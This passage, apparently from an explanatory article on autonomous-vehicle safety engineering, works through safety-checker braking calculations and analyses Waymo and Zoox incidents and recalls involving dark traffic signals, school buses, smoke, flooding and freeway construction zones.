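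The backup has to take over while it can still succeed. Suppose a car is travelling at 10 m/s towards a stationary object 20 metres away, and the backup brakes at 4 m/s². The car needs 10² / 8 = 12.5 metres to stop, so it can travel another 7.5 metres, or three-quarters of a second, before the backup must brake. If the learned planner proposes to continue at the same speed for half a second, the checker can allow it. If the planner proposes a full second, the checker must reject the trajectory, because the car would end it 10 metres from the object, too close for the backup to stop in time.

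The checker doesn't need to identify an object, so it can respond to a sofa on the motorway as readily as to a car, as long as the sensors detect something there. It can also limit the car's speed so that the car can stop within the distance its sensors cover. With a response time of half a second and the same braking, the car may drive at up to 49 km/h if the sensors show 30 metres of clear road, but only 26 km/h if they show 10 metres.

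These limits depend on what the software judges to be clear road. If a program discards smoke as sensor noise, the checker may treat the road behind the smoke as empty. Standing water has a flat surface and may not register as an obstacle at all. In April 2026, a Waymo car came to a flooded section of road that it could not drive through, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). NHTSA explains in its recall notice that, on faster roads, the software could slow the car as a precaution but still let it drive into the water.

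If the car can't continue, it needs a fallback. At the level of automation that Waymo claims for its cars, no driver has to take over, and the system has to bring the car to a safe stop by itself. It might leave the road at the next exit, pull over to the kerb or stop in its lane. Stopping in the lane is the easiest option for a system that is damaged or can't interpret the situation, but it causes the most trouble for the traffic behind.

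### Dark traffic signals in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company's cars are designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The specification therefore covered the situation, but a car could also request confirmation before crossing, and the outage caused a surge in these requests. Some answers came late, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

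*Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes videos of several cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. Some of the robotaxis were blocking one another, according to a commentary from Stanford University's Center for Internet and Society. Clearing such a jam may require freeing particular cars first, which is difficult if the software and the remote staff treat each car separately.

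A small calculation shows how quickly a backlog can grow. Suppose 20 remote workers each need 30 seconds per request, so together they can answer 40 a minute. On a normal day, the fleet sends ten a minute and nobody waits long. During a power cut it sends 60, so the backlog grows by 20 a minute. After half an hour, 600 cars are waiting, and the next one to ask will wait 15 minutes. (These figures are invented, as Waymo published neither the number of requests nor the waiting times.)

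Waiting for confirmation at a dark signal is a reasonable precaution for a single car. It fails when hundreds of cars do it at once, as they will in a power cut, because they run the same software. Developers therefore also need to specify what a car does while it waits and what it does if no answer comes. For example, it could clear the junction before asking, or proceed as at a four-way stop after 20 seconds without an answer.

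Waymo eventually paused its service, had its cars pull over and park, and returned them to their depots in waves. It then began giving the cars information about regional power cuts so that they would cross dark junctions "more decisively". It also said it was revising its confirmation procedure, which dated from its early deployment, to suit the larger fleet.

More decisive driving also has a risk, because police officers were directing traffic at some of the dark junctions, and their signals override the four-way-stop rule. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that Waymo recalled its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles in November 2026 because they might not stay stopped for police hand signals. Waymo had fixed the software before the recall.

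### When the person gives the wrong answer

A fast answer from a remote worker can also be wrong. On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car asked remote assistance, "is this a school bus with active signals?" A worker in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the stopped bus, and nobody was hurt.

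The car was right to stop at first, but its request for help led it to start moving again. Developers could prevent this by letting a remote worker keep a car stopped but not release it while its sensors still detect an extended stop arm. However, nobody could then remotely release a car whose sensors had mistaken something else for a stop arm. A second worker could check the answer in such cases, though the car would wait longer. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause, and its preliminary report doesn't explain why the worker answered "No".

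### Recording a failure and finding its cause

Developers need more than a video of the car's mistake to revise its specification. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a letter to Waymo about school buses, is a good example of what to record. For each incident, NHTSA asked for the software version, whether the car was within its operational design domain, and when it requested remote assistance. It also asked for video starting at least 30 seconds before the incident, the car's planned path, and the paths it had predicted for other road users.

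With this information, developers can try to tell whether a requirement was missing or the car failed to meet an existing one. In the first case, they have to decide what the car should do and write it down. In the second, they have to repair the component that failed. If they mistake a missing requirement for a weak component, they may collect thousands of new training images without ever deciding what the car should do after a correct detection.

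NHTSA also asked how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus. Without that number, nobody can calculate a failure rate from the incident count or tell whether a decline in incidents means a fix worked.

### The school-bus recall

In December 2025, Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles because they could stop for a school bus and then drive on too early. Waymo explained in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that the cars had a feature to keep them from getting in the way of priority vehicles, which include school buses. While a car was stopped for a bus, the software could classify it as blocking that bus or another priority vehicle and move it out of the way.

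The feature had existed for some time, but it began causing this behaviour only when a software release on 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users intended to do. Waymo's monitoring recorded the first known case on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph, then drove on while the stop arm was still out. Engineers found the fault in October, after noticing that such events had become more frequent. Between 5 and 17 November, Waymo updated every affected car so that staying still for the bus took priority over keeping out of the way.

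The duty to remain stopped was already a requirement, since Texas law, for example, contained it and the cars usually began to obey it. The specification may have lacked an order of priority between two sensible rules. If nobody had specified that order, the gap was harmless until the new predictions brought the rules into conflict. Alternatively, the developers may have specified the right order but implemented it badly. The recall report doesn't show which happened.

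It is also unclear whether a learned component was at fault. Predictors are often neural networks, but Waymo mentions only changes to "the method for predicting the intended behavior of other agents". This could mean a retrained network, a new hand-written rule or a change in how the planner used the predictions. An alarm for unfamiliar scenes might not have helped, because the car had recognised the bus and was applying a rule meant for such vehicles.

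### Further violations after the update

The Austin school district kept reporting violations. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026) gives a total of 24 by mid-January. The district counted five after Waymo announced the update on 5 November, but some of those cars may not yet have received it, because the rollout took until 17 November. In early December, the district lent Waymo seven school buses for a four-hour test with two cars. The district's head of transport said two or three more violations followed.

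Even a perfect result in such a test would not have ruled out a rare fault. If each car had met a bus every two minutes, the test would have contained 240 encounters. A fault that appears once in 1,000 encounters would have had a 79% chance of going unnoticed.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a formal query into whether Waymo's software fix was adequate, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The query covers 2,895 vehicles. NHTSA says that most of the incidents it identified happened after Waymo had finished the fix, and it wants to determine their causes. It has not found that the fix failed. Waymo says it has received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's blog post *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

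The January incident shows why the causes matter. That car drove on because a remote worker gave it a wrong answer, and not, as far as the preliminary report shows, because it was trying to keep out of the way of a priority vehicle. Waymo may have removed the fault described in the recall while another fault led to the same violation. The difference hardly matters to the district or to a child crossing the road, but engineers who test only the repaired fault will miss the other one. They also need to test the whole requirement, which is that the car must not pass the bus for any reason, including bad advice.

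Human drivers pass school buses far more often. Ekbatani reports that cameras on Austin's buses record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year. After the update, Waymo said it believed its cars handled these situations better than people do, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*. This could be true, but we can't confirm it from the published incident counts without knowing the number of encounters. A competent and careful driver would stay stopped, so doing better than the average driver isn't enough to meet that standard.

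### The smoke recall

On 20 June 2026, an empty Zoox robotaxi drove into a fire scene hidden by heavy smoke. Firefighters had not yet closed the road with cones. The car braked hard, tried to steer away and stopped, then reversed with guidance from a remote worker. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), which Zoox filed on 16 July, covers 105 vehicles whose software "may not detect and respond to heavy smoke" in certain situations. Nobody was injured, and Zoox found no similar events.

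The company updated the software on 15 July, less than four weeks after the incident. It said the update enhanced the car's "existing capability" to detect and respond to smoke. That suggests the car didn't meet a known requirement, which ISO calls a performance insufficiency. But the existing capability may have covered only some kinds of smoke, or the car may have detected smoke but had no rule for what to do at an emergency scene. In either case, part of the requirement would have been missing too.

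Zoox left the report's cause field blank and did not say whether its smoke detection is learned. More training images of smoke might solve the problem if a trained detector missed the smoke, but they would not if the detector worked and the planner had no suitable response.

The event also shows the limits of relying on another party's safeguards. The cones that firefighters later placed across two of the three lanes gave the software a familiar signal, but the first car to arrive had only the smoke to go by. Until the update was ready, Zoox strengthened its measures to keep cars away from active fires, which depend on someone knowing where the fires are.

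### Restricting where the car drives

When developers can't yet make a car behave correctly in a situation, they can revise the operational design domain to exclude it. After the flooding incident, Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps while it worked on the software. This is quick, but the car still has to avoid the excluded situation reliably, and its maps may not show a sudden flood.

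Such a restriction can also end too early. Waymo had kept its cars off freeways because they had entered construction zones. It began updating the software on 16 June 2026 and resumed freeway driving on 25 June, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Rivers reports eight more incidents with closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. Paoletto (2026) explains in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that California then banned the cars from its freeways from 11 November, citing repeated entries into active construction zones despite Waymo's corrections.

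Waymo stopped freeway driving in its other markets too and issued a second recall, but had no final software fix for it by the end of November. None of these incidents caused a collision or an injury. In one, police cars were driving slowly across the lanes to hold back traffic, and a Waymo car moved onto the shoulder to overtake them. A rule about cones and closure signs would not cover that manoeuvre, because the police had closed the road with moving vehicles.
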